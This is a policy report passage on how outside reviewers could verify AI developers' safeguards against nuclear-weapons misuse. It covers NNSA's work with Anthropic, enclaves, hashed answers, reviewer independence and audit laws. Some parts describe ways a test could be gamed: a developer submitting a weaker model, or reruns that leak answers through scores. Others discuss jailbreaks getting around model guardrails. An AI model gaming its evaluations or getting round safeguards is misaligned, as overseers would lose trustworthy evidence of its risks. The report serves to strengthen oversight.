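On 30 June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, developed with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). It is the first cloud authorised to process such data across the whole organisation. It links dispersed laboratories, plants and other sites and gives them common tools for design, simulation and data analysis. NNSA will also use it for its part in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI.

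For model testing, the main advantage is that specialists at several laboratories could work on one copy of the model. One laboratory could write the questions and another could grade the answers, or two teams could search separately for worrying answers so that the reviewer can estimate how many both missed. The company would need to transfer each new version only once. Speed also matters to NNSA. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said the government could no longer live with procurement cycles of five to seven years.

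NNSA did not list tests of companies' models among the uses of its new cloud, which runs on Amazon's equipment. The cloud's announced authorisation is for Secret data, so a test with Top Secret questions would need another system. Axios described the system for the 2024 tests of Claude as a top secret environment, so the new cloud may not be able to replace it for every question. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and makes its own models, so a competitor such as Google might want firm assurances before putting its model weights there. The cloud makes repeated tests more practical, but there is no public evidence that NNSA has run one on it.

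### What NNSA and Anthropic exchanged

The work on the nuclear classifier avoided most of these steps because each side gave the other a substitute for its secret information. NNSA wrote its list of risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive, though Anthropic has not said which level. The list is probably unclassified, since Anthropic used it to build a filter for a commercial product and planned to share its approach with the industry. It could still be restricted, because under the federal rules in the eCFR, even unclassified material with topics from the Energy Department's classification guides may go only to people who need it. An outside reviewer should ask for the list's exact status before assuming that anyone can see it.

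The *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* is a public precedent for such a list. It helps people recognise unmarked documents that may contain secrets. It is only an awareness tool, and nobody can use it to declassify anything, but it shows that the government can name sensitive subjects without revealing what is secret about them. NNSA's indicators probably had to be more specific, because they separate worrying conversations from innocent ones on the same subject.

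Anthropic used the set of synthetic prompts instead of real conversations to protect privacy, a spokesperson told FedScoop. NNSA learned how the classifier handled these prompts, and Anthropic learned whether NNSA agreed with the labels, without either side seeing the information the other most wanted to protect.

This was a sensible compromise, but it left each party unable to check part of the other's work. Anthropic could not learn which subjects NNSA had left out, and NNSA had no user conversations, so it could not judge the classifier in real use. Anthropic alone decided that the flagged conversations about the Middle East were harmless, which was presumably easy. A series of ordinary-looking engineering questions could be much harder to judge, and company staff without access to classified information might clear it by mistake. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing that Anthropic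 will send NNSA a small random sample of cleared conversations, with identifying details removed and a proper legal basis for sharing them.

CAISI and UK AISI had much closer access when they tested Anthropic's other safeguards. Anthropic gave them its detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. Anyone testing the nuclear safeguards needs the same documents, and Anthropic should be able to share them with a cleared team fairly easily because the secrets in them are its own. Sharing NNSA's criteria with Anthropic is harder.

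The classifier itself could also leak information, because someone who could send it unlimited prompts and see every score might work out which subjects NNSA worries about. If Anthropic shares the classifier with other companies, each of them will have to limit that kind of access.

### Testing without sharing secrets

Special hardware and cryptography could let the two sides use real secrets in a test without revealing them to each other. None of the methods below is publicly known to have been used on classified nuclear questions.

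#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't ordinarily read what is inside. A test could work as follows:

1. The company and the government agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, with a fingerprint of the code.
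3. Each side checks the attestation. The company then sends its encrypted weights, and the government its encrypted questions and answers.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as the total score.
5. The program deletes the weights, the questions and the transcripts.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has run a pilot of this kind with Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used harmless stand-ins for the model and the questions, so it demonstrated the procedure without risking real secrets.

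Enclaves can fail if an attacker has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, university researchers extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. For a test that uses classified nuclear information, the machine would presumably have to be in a government facility, because the Energy Department's definition of classified matter includes electronic data at rest and in transit. The enclave would then mainly protect the company's model weights from the government, and the company would still have to trust the government not to attack the hardware.

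A total score can also reveal whether individual answers are right. If a company reruns the test after changing one answer and the score rises from 180 to 181, it learns that the new answer is right. The program should therefore allow only a few runs and release rounded scores. The test can't replace expert questioning, because the specialists have to read the model's answers to decide what to ask next.

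#### Hashed answers

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of text but nobody can turn back into the text. Paul Bricman, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that experts publish test questions with hashes of the correct answers. A company would put the questions to its model, hash the replies and count the matches, so the experts would not have to hand over an answer key. This method is much cheaper than an enclave and needs no special hardware.

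The method works only for answers with one exact form, and people can sometimes guess those answers. If an answer is a whole number between 1 and 10,000 and each guess takes a second to hash, a single computer can try every possibility in less than three hours. A longer answer is harder to guess, but the model is less likely to give it in exactly the expected words.

Hashed answers pose a worse problem for nuclear secrets, because the company learns from a match that its model's answer is correct, and people with clearances must not confirm that. The questions may be sensitive too. The Energy Department classifies anything that contains or reveals classified information, and a hash arguably does if someone can guess the answer behind it. Hashed answers therefore suit unclassified stand-in tests, such as a shared industry test of specialised but harmless engineering. For Restricted Data, they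 would have to stay inside a classified system, where they add little.

#### Proof of which model was tested

A company could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it sells, on purpose or by mistake. The simplest protection is for the company to publish a hash of the model's weights before the test. The testers compute the hash of the file they receive, and an inspector later does the same on the company's servers. If even one number in the file has changed, the hashes won't match. This is inconvenient because companies often compress or adjust a model without making it more dangerous.

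The hash proves only that two files are the same. To show that the answers came from that file, the test could use an enclave's attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data behind it. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues showed how to use zero-knowledge proofs to verify a model's test score while keeping its weights secret.

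The main obstacle is computing time. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported the same year that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a thousand runs would take more than ten days, and larger models would take longer. The proof also would not cover the quality of the questions, the filters around the model or the tools that customers can add. At present, a hash combined with an inspector's access to the company's servers seems a better use of money.

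### How inspectors check warheads

Arms control experts have a similar problem. An inspector needs to know that the object a country is about to dismantle is a real warhead, but the country has to keep the warhead's design secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution from the US national laboratories. Inspectors compare the object with a "golden copy" that they already trust, perhaps because they chose it at random from deployed weapons. The comparison has to expose fakes and accept genuine objects without revealing the design.

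The measurements contain sensitive details, so an information barrier stands between the detector and the inspector and shows only the agreed result. Both sides then have to trust the barrier. Checking a modern chip with millions of microscopic parts for hidden functions is extremely difficult. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier without digital electronics, using about 500 ordinary parts that are large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the raw, potentially sensitive detector signals. The inspector sees counts, and an added layer of material, whose thickness is undisclosed, keeps the counts from revealing the object's properties. In a demonstration, the system distinguished a stand-in for a genuine component from a fake. The team admits that someone could still tamper with parts before delivery, and that it has not worked out how to certify the detector and other equipment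 around the barrier.

Two of these ideas would transfer well. A reviewer could take a model's reference fingerprint from a randomly chosen server that is handling customers' requests, instead of accepting a file the company sends. Test designers could also keep the part that releases results very small. A language model can't run on 500 components, but a simple device or short program that outputs one number is much easier to inspect than the system behind it.

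The comparison with warhead inspection fails when testers need to learn what a model can do. Warhead inspectors only need a yes or no answer on whether two objects match. Model testers have no reference copy of a safe model to compare against, and their useful evidence comes from long conversations, which would lose most of their value if an information barrier reduced them to a count.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest widely used inspection systems had no known major failures. An earlier system, which concentrated on the nuclear facilities that countries had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Similarly, a company could run a version of its model elsewhere with the filters off, as happened on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and even a flawless test of the declared model would miss it. The agreement should require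 a list of every version in use and let the reviewer look for others.

Baker recommends that treaties on AI chips start with a limited system that people can extend, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. His advice also applies to verifying AI companies' safeguards. A company and NNSA could begin with one model, one unclassified test and a published fingerprint, then add classified questions once both sides trust the procedure.

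### A public summary

The public doesn't need to see the questions to learn whether someone did a serious test. The summary below uses an imaginary model and invented numbers. Classification officials would still have to approve each entry.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model X 4.2, with the fingerprint of its weights; tested without safeguards and then as sold |
| Testers | Six cleared specialists from two laboratories, none of whom worked on the filters, and one company engineer |
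| Test size | 240 fixed questions and 60 expert sessions |
| Tester hours | 900 hours over seven weeks |
| Baseline | Search engines and open-weight models available on the first day |
| Pass criteria | Set before testing: no serious uplift in any session with the safeguards on |
| Result | Not met at first; met after repairs and a retest |
| Unresolved findings | Two, neither serious; repairs due by 1 June |
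| Coverage | Testers did not cover one of the agreed subject areas |
| Withheld information | Four items at the government's request, one at the company's |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the company releases a more capable version |

NNSA and Anthropic could probably have published most of this for the 2024 tests of Claude. A count of hours or sessions would not help a weapons designer, but it would let outsiders tell a brief demonstration from a determined search. The entry on withheld information is also useful because companies could otherwise cite national security to hide commercially embarrassing results.

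The summary should leave out the questions, the model's answers and any working method of getting round the filters. It should also leave out scores by subject, because a proliferator would learn from them which stages of weapons work the model is good at. The detailed risk indicators belong in the classified or restricted version for a similar reason.

Bad results are the hardest to handle, because announcing that a model gives serious help with weapons work would advertise it to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Software security researchers deal with this problem by telling the company first, giving it a set time to fix the flaw, and then publishing. A reviewer could follow the same timetable and report the original failure together with the retest. This would not work for an open-weight model already in circulation, so testers have to finish before such a model is released.

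The parties should set the publication date before they know the result. If they publish only when the model passes, readers will soon learn to interpret silence as a failure, and withholding the result will not keep it secret. A company that needs more time can still publish the entries on the model, the testers and the hours on the set date, and mark the result as pending until a stated day.

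## Choosing a reviewer who is independent

Reviewers who know enough to judge safeguards against nuclear misuse tend to have ties to the AI companies or the government, so choosing one means working out which ties could change the result of the review.

### Five tests of independence

The most familiar test of independence is who pays the reviewer. A reviewer hoping for another contract has a reason to go easy on the company. A fixed fee paid before the work starts reduces this incentive, and funding from someone other than the company removes most of it. However, a government department that funds a review can also prefer a particular result.

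It matters whether a reviewer helped build the safeguard, because people tend to overlook the same thing twice. A specialist who leaves a subject off the safeguard's list of dangerous topics will probably leave it out of the test too.

Buyers have mixed motives. They want to know whether a product is dangerous and often have the bargaining power to find out. But once a department has announced a purchase and encouraged its staff to use the product, a bad test result would embarrass the people who chose it.

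If either side can end the review at any time, it can do so when the results start to look bad. Few companies would accept a review they could never leave, so a realistic agreement would let them leave but require whichever side ends the review to announce the date and what work is unfinished.

Outsiders benefit most from a reviewer's right to publish, which government testers often lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum releases its nuclear-related work only after careful review by domain experts, because a publication could itself be hazardous. This caution is justified, but the Forum's members are the AI companies,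 so an outsider would want to know who picks the experts and whether they can insist on publishing unfavorable findings.

A reviewer can do well on all five tests and still learn little. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says it aimed to assess the documents, not the models. The center needed nobody's permission for this and could publish what it liked. Such a review can show that a company has stopped reporting on nuclear risk, but not whether its filter works.

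### NNSA's several roles

NNSA's testing of what Claude knew was more independent than the rest of its work, and about as independent as a government partner's work is likely to be. As far as is known, its staff had not helped build any of the model's safeguards when they began questioning it in April 2024. They also had good reason to be thorough, because the agency would share the blame if a chatbot it had tested gave a proliferator real help.

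NNSA was less independent when it validated the classifier, because it was partly checking its own work.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) also belongs to the Energy Department, which buys and promotes AI, above all through the Genesis Mission. In *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025), the agency advertises its commitment to deploying and rapidly advancing the technology. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with the department under the same programme that could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. It hoped to give researchers Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for them. Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department, alongside introducing Claude at Livermore. A finding that the classifier didn't work would have undermined a project that Anthropic was citing in support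 of a larger deal.

NNSA also spends its own money on AI. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reports that the agency's weapons office is paying Amazon Web Services $10 million to test AI in a classified cloud, as part of a $30 million contract. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, but FedScoop does not report that any of this money was for Claude. The conflict of interest is milder because NNSA's nonproliferation staff do different work from the office paying for the pilot, but the same administrator is responsible for both.

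Nothing public suggests that these ties changed a test result. The difficulty is that outsiders can't rule it out while NNSA's findings remain secret.

Anthropic justifies the partnership by arguing that nuclear information is too sensitive for a private company to evaluate these risks alone, and that the two sides each supplied what the other lacked. This is a strong argument for letting NNSA help build the filter. Hardly anyone outside the government could lawfully have written the indicators, so a rule against such help would have left Anthropic with a worse classifier. It is a much weaker argument for relying on NNSA to check the finished filter. Anthropic also hopes other developers will copy the arrangement. If they do, more chatbots will have a nuclear filter, but NNSA will have helped build every filter it might later have to judge.

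Heidy Khlaaf also asked in the WIRED article whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive national security data. The classifier work probably involved little such data, so her worry applies more to the Genesis Mission, for which Anthropic said Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research. A company with that access has a lot to lose by quarreling with the department, so it may hesitate to complain about a careless test.

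The two sides can reduce both problems by separating testing from sales. The testing agreement should forbid the company from training its models on the testers' questions, and the officials who negotiate purchases should have no say in the test.

### After the ban of February 2026

The risk of relying on one government partner became clear at the end of February 2026. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A retired general quoted in PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* said people across the government were already using Claude, including in classified settings.

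An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. In the statement Salem quotes, the spokesperson announced no decision on the nuclear tests.

The tests had apparently continued until then. According to the excerpts in Briefly, Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that NNSA had been red teaming successive Claude models in its secure cloud and giving the company feedback. She did not name the models.

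What happened afterwards is unclear. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic is known to have announced that the tests stopped, continued or resumed.

The law probably did not prevent NNSA from continuing. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that by April Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government while its court case continued. An administration official told Axios that the Energy Department would want Anthropic's help, though with protecting the electricity grid from hackers. In August a federal court sided with Anthropic against the wider restrictions, but none of this obliged NNSA to test anything.

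Anthropic's later system cards are weak evidence that the tests ended. The table of contents in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists weapons evaluations only for chemical and biological risks. But the company had dropped nuclear thresholds from its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, a few days before the President's order, so the nuclear heading in its earlier cards would probably have disappeared even if the tests had continued.

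A dispute over how the military could use Claude, not over whether Claude could help someone build a bomb, put at risk the only classified nuclear tests of the model that anyone has described publicly. A reviewer should therefore give a company no credit for NNSA testing after February 2026 unless it can produce a dated result for a named model. To protect testing from future disputes, the company and the agency should keep the testing agreement separate from any purchase and name a second reviewer who can take over.

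### When one agency sets and applies the standard

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 covers classified tests of hacking abilities, not nuclear weapons. A future nuclear review could easily follow the same design.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several departments to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models meet that threshold after consulting other officials. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish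 any. It also rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence.

The critics want different things:

- Congressman Don Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected to what companies may still release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).
- The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It adds that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing funds.
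- The law firm analysis in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form, but points to the substantial government machinery behind it.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that if the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, nobody outside has the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, much as agencies do under FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for who can be a trusted partner.

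Her objection is sound. The NSA director must consult other officials, which gives some protection, but they all work for the President and none has a veto under the order. The NSA may also want to use the models it judges. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites one report that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on sensitive government systems, and another that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute with the company.

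A nuclear version of this order could let NNSA write the questions, set the pass mark and grade the answers, while its parent department bought the product. Outside assessors would add time and cost, as Liu acknowledges. Having one body set the pass mark and another grade the answers would also help and would be cheaper, provided neither could change the other's work after testing begins.

### The decision on Mythos 5

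On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a national security threat, according to an Axios report relayed by Demir (2026) in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*. The administration did not publish its criteria for the decision. An unnamed source said that the officials gave no details, and that Anthropic had completed pre-release testing with the government and had approval to deploy Fable. That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter restricting who could use the models and where.

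The letter barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for all its customers. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government feared people could get around the models' guardrails. Anthropic replied that it believed no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

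On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reported that the administration then lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported the end of the ban on 1 July.

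Each step may have been reasonable. A newly discovered jailbreak can make a sound approval out of date overnight, and officials may have had good reasons not to describe it. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites sources who said that personality clashes had played a part and that the government had acted hastily. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the decision, arguing that Mythos models were good at hacking but "not uniquely good". An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic repaired the flaw, officials changed their minds, or both.

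The government could have named the testers and the standard, and published the number of successful attempts before and after any repair, without revealing how the jailbreak worked. Without these facts, neither the ban nor the clearance is good evidence about the safeguards. The same problem affects other developers. OpenAI, for example, limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Companies should not present such a clearance as an independent review.

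### Other possible reviewers

The FFRDCs that Liu proposes include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. But she chose them for hacking tests, and none designs nuclear weapons, so they would need outside specialists for a nuclear check. They also depend on their sponsors. The NSA sponsors the computing center, so the center would be an odd choice to check the NSA's judgement. The Pentagon, which funds the others, has been in court with Anthropic. FFRDC status doesn't guarantee independence from NNSA either, because NNSA's own laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are FFRDCs too.

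A second weapons laboratory would have the necessary knowledge. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's warhead work, and their rivalry gives each a reason to find the other's mistakes. If one laboratory helped with the indicators, another could write a new test without seeing them. Anthropic thanks the national laboratories for their help with the classifier but does not name them, so a reviewer would first have to find out which took part. This arrangement would be better at catching technical errors than at detecting institutional pressure, because all three weapons laboratories work for NNSA and use commercial AI.

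Cleared staff at a private evaluator would probably be better at getting a model to perform at its best. For its September 2026 models, Anthropic ran most evaluations itself but used biology tests developed with outside organisations such as SecureBio. METR tested the models for signs of automated AI research. Private evaluators can also compare several companies' models, but they may want future business from the developer they are reviewing. They also need the developer's permission to test an unprotected model and a government sponsor for their staff to see weapons information, so either the company or the government could end the review.

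The Energy Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could check whether NNSA ran the tests that people attribute to it. The office reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, and it has broad access to the department's records. Its auditors could look into conflicts of interest without knowing any weapons physics, though they would need outside experts to judge the test questions. But the President can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did with more than a dozen across the government in January 2025.

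GAO has more protection, because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. It regularly audits NNSA and has already tested chatbots covertly on other dangerous subjects. This makes it the best candidate for finding out what happened to the tests of Claude after February 2026. Covertly testing chatbots on nuclear weapons would be much harder, because investigators couldn't type classified questions into a public product, and GAO has no general right to demand a model without safeguards from a company.

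Among allied governments, Britain is the obvious choice, because a 1958 agreement lets it exchange information on weapon design with the United States. UK AISI could attack the filters while specialists from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment judged the answers. Neither is known to have helped with the classifier, and their staff don't depend on the Energy Department for their careers. The US government would still have to approve the exchange of secrets, and it could cut off access at short notice. The directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so British testers would presumably have lost access to both models.

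A standing panel could draw on cleared scientists whose main jobs are elsewhere. The best-known example is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' work on how plutonium parts age in warheads, so outsiders have checked the laboratories on a classified subject before. Its members work part-time, so they are better suited to judging evidence than to months of red teaming. JASON also depends on its sponsors. When the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, NNSA stepped in to fund the group. A panel judging NNSA's work would need money from Congress or several agencies.

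The panel should be large enough to reveal disagreements. When experts tested Mythos 5.1 on chemistry, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. If Anthropic had relied on only one expert, its conclusion would have depended on which one it picked. A nuclear panel should publish the range of its members' ratings as well as the average, if classification officials allow it.

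### Dividing the work

None of these bodies has both full independence and all the necessary knowledge. The parties could divide the work among several reviewers so that nobody has to judge their own contribution.

| Job | Suitable body | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up the risk indicators | NNSA | It does not grade the final test |
| Write and grade a new test | A second weapons laboratory | Its specialists did not work on the filter |
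| Attack the filters | UK AISI or a private evaluator | The company cannot end the work without announcing it |
| Check the records of the tests | GAO | It can see NNSA's classified files |
| Judge the evidence and sign the public summary | A standing scientific panel | NNSA is not its only source of money |

This would be expensive, and a company may be able to arrange only one addition to NNSA's work. A new test by a second laboratory would probably improve the technical evidence most, because its specialists already have clearances and suitable computers. But it would not satisfy someone who distrusts NNSA as an institution. A GAO audit of the records would be more useful to that person, even though it would reveal less about how well the filter works.

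## Using audit laws and voluntary commitments

By December 2026 the European Union, three American states and the White House had produced laws or agreements on outside checks of AI models. None of them requires a company to let a nuclear specialist examine its safeguards, even if the specialist has the necessary security clearances and no ties to the company.

| Instrument | Does it require an outside check? | Who does the checking | When |
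|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Independent evaluators the company appoints | For each new model with systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | No, but the company must disclose any outside evaluation | Anyone the company chooses | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, they prepare the ground for auditors | Verification organisations and registered auditors | State agencies are carrying them out |
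| New York RAISE Act | No, it relies on disclosure | Anyone the company chooses | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Auditors | From 2028 |
| White House accord | Only as a voluntary promise | Internal and external auditors | Signed in September 2026 |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code of practice of July 2025 explains how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way of meeting the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

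The code requires every signatory to that chapter to assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to consider nuclear weapons, even though their best-known frameworks set no nuclear threshold. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or they looked for evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search.

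For nuclear weapons, companies could easily come to rely on the exception for a failed search as a matter of routine. Few people are legally allowed to discuss weapon design, and they usually need a government's permission to take on outside work. A company could advertise for a month, hear from nobody suitable and still comply, as long as it allowed for the extra uncertainty. It could also hire biologists and argue that the combined category, which includes nuclear risk, has had its outside test. Anyone relying on the code should therefore find out who tested the model for nuclear risk specifically and, if nobody did, ask for evidence of the search, such as the advertisement.

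Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. After release, they must also give outside evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which evaluators need to test its capabilities. But the code can't give these evaluators access to American nuclear secrets, and the AI Office has no weapons laboratory that could judge the model's answers.

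### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The report must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require developers to use them. The law covers the risk that a model gives expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon, if that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. A company could use this exclusion to dismiss the danger Oliver Stephenson described, that a model could combine information from scattered papers. However, a combination that nobody has published is arguably not publicly available in a similar form.

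SB 53 does not require an audit, but it is still useful to a nuclear reviewer. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading claim about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework for complying with the law covers nuclear threats, so the state can enforce the promises it makes about them. A company may redact its publications for national security, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe and justify what it removed. If a company says little about its nuclear tests because of secrecy, a reviewer should therefore be able to see a redaction.

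New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, but it gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws could make it easier for companies to find a competent auditor, but don't require them to hire one.

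Illinois goes further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, under which audits start in 2028. How much the audits help will depend on the standard auditors use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation refers to companies' own frameworks. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI follows its framework would find little to check on nuclear weapons, because the framework lists them as a research category, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a US non-profit. OpenAI could pass such an audit without having tested a nuclear filter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* avoided this problem by grading every company on the same 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

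In November 2026, California's government released a report proposing state standards for all large developers. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals need legislation to become binding. Even then, a state can't authorise its regulators to read Restricted Data, so the findings they receive would have to exclude any classified nuclear annex unless the regulators held federal clearances.

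CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The state could assign auditors itself and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. For nuclear work, this would remove the company's influence over the choice of auditor, but the federal government would still control security clearances.

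### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. An audit that covered only hacking or loss of control could satisfy the accord's general aim without testing safeguards against nuclear misuse. A company that cites the accord as evidence for those safeguards should therefore be able to produce auditor's instructions that mention nuclear misuse.

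Two of the signatories had already promised evaluators closer access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside a developer instead of testing a finished model from a distance. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, again called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

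*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that embedded assessments allow deeper and more flexible study of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. This argument applies well to nuclear filters. An evaluator with access to the live system could have noticed within days that Anthropic's biological filters were off on its human feedback platforms.

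The promise of access doesn't guarantee that any evaluator will know about nuclear weapons, or specify what happens if one reports a failure the company would rather keep quiet. Four days after Amodei's essay, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. The groups want mandatory, independent audits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. These institutions would help with a nuclear review if they included weapons specialists.

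Until a law requires more, the details have to go into a contract. For a nuclear review, the contract should specify which products and logs the evaluator can see, who may end the placement, and on what grounds. It should also let the evaluator report a nuclear concern directly to a cleared official without asking the company first.

### Proposals that would use government nuclear experts

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department that includes classified testing and red teaming. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before deploying them and hand over material such as model weights on request. Developers that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

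The bill would remove the company's veto, which is the biggest weakness of NNSA's arrangement with Anthropic. But it covers dangers from advanced AI in general, so the department could spend its effort on other risks. It would also leave testing with a department that buys and promotes AI. An amendment could require the department to make a separate finding on nuclear risk for each model, and require another body to check how the department reached it.

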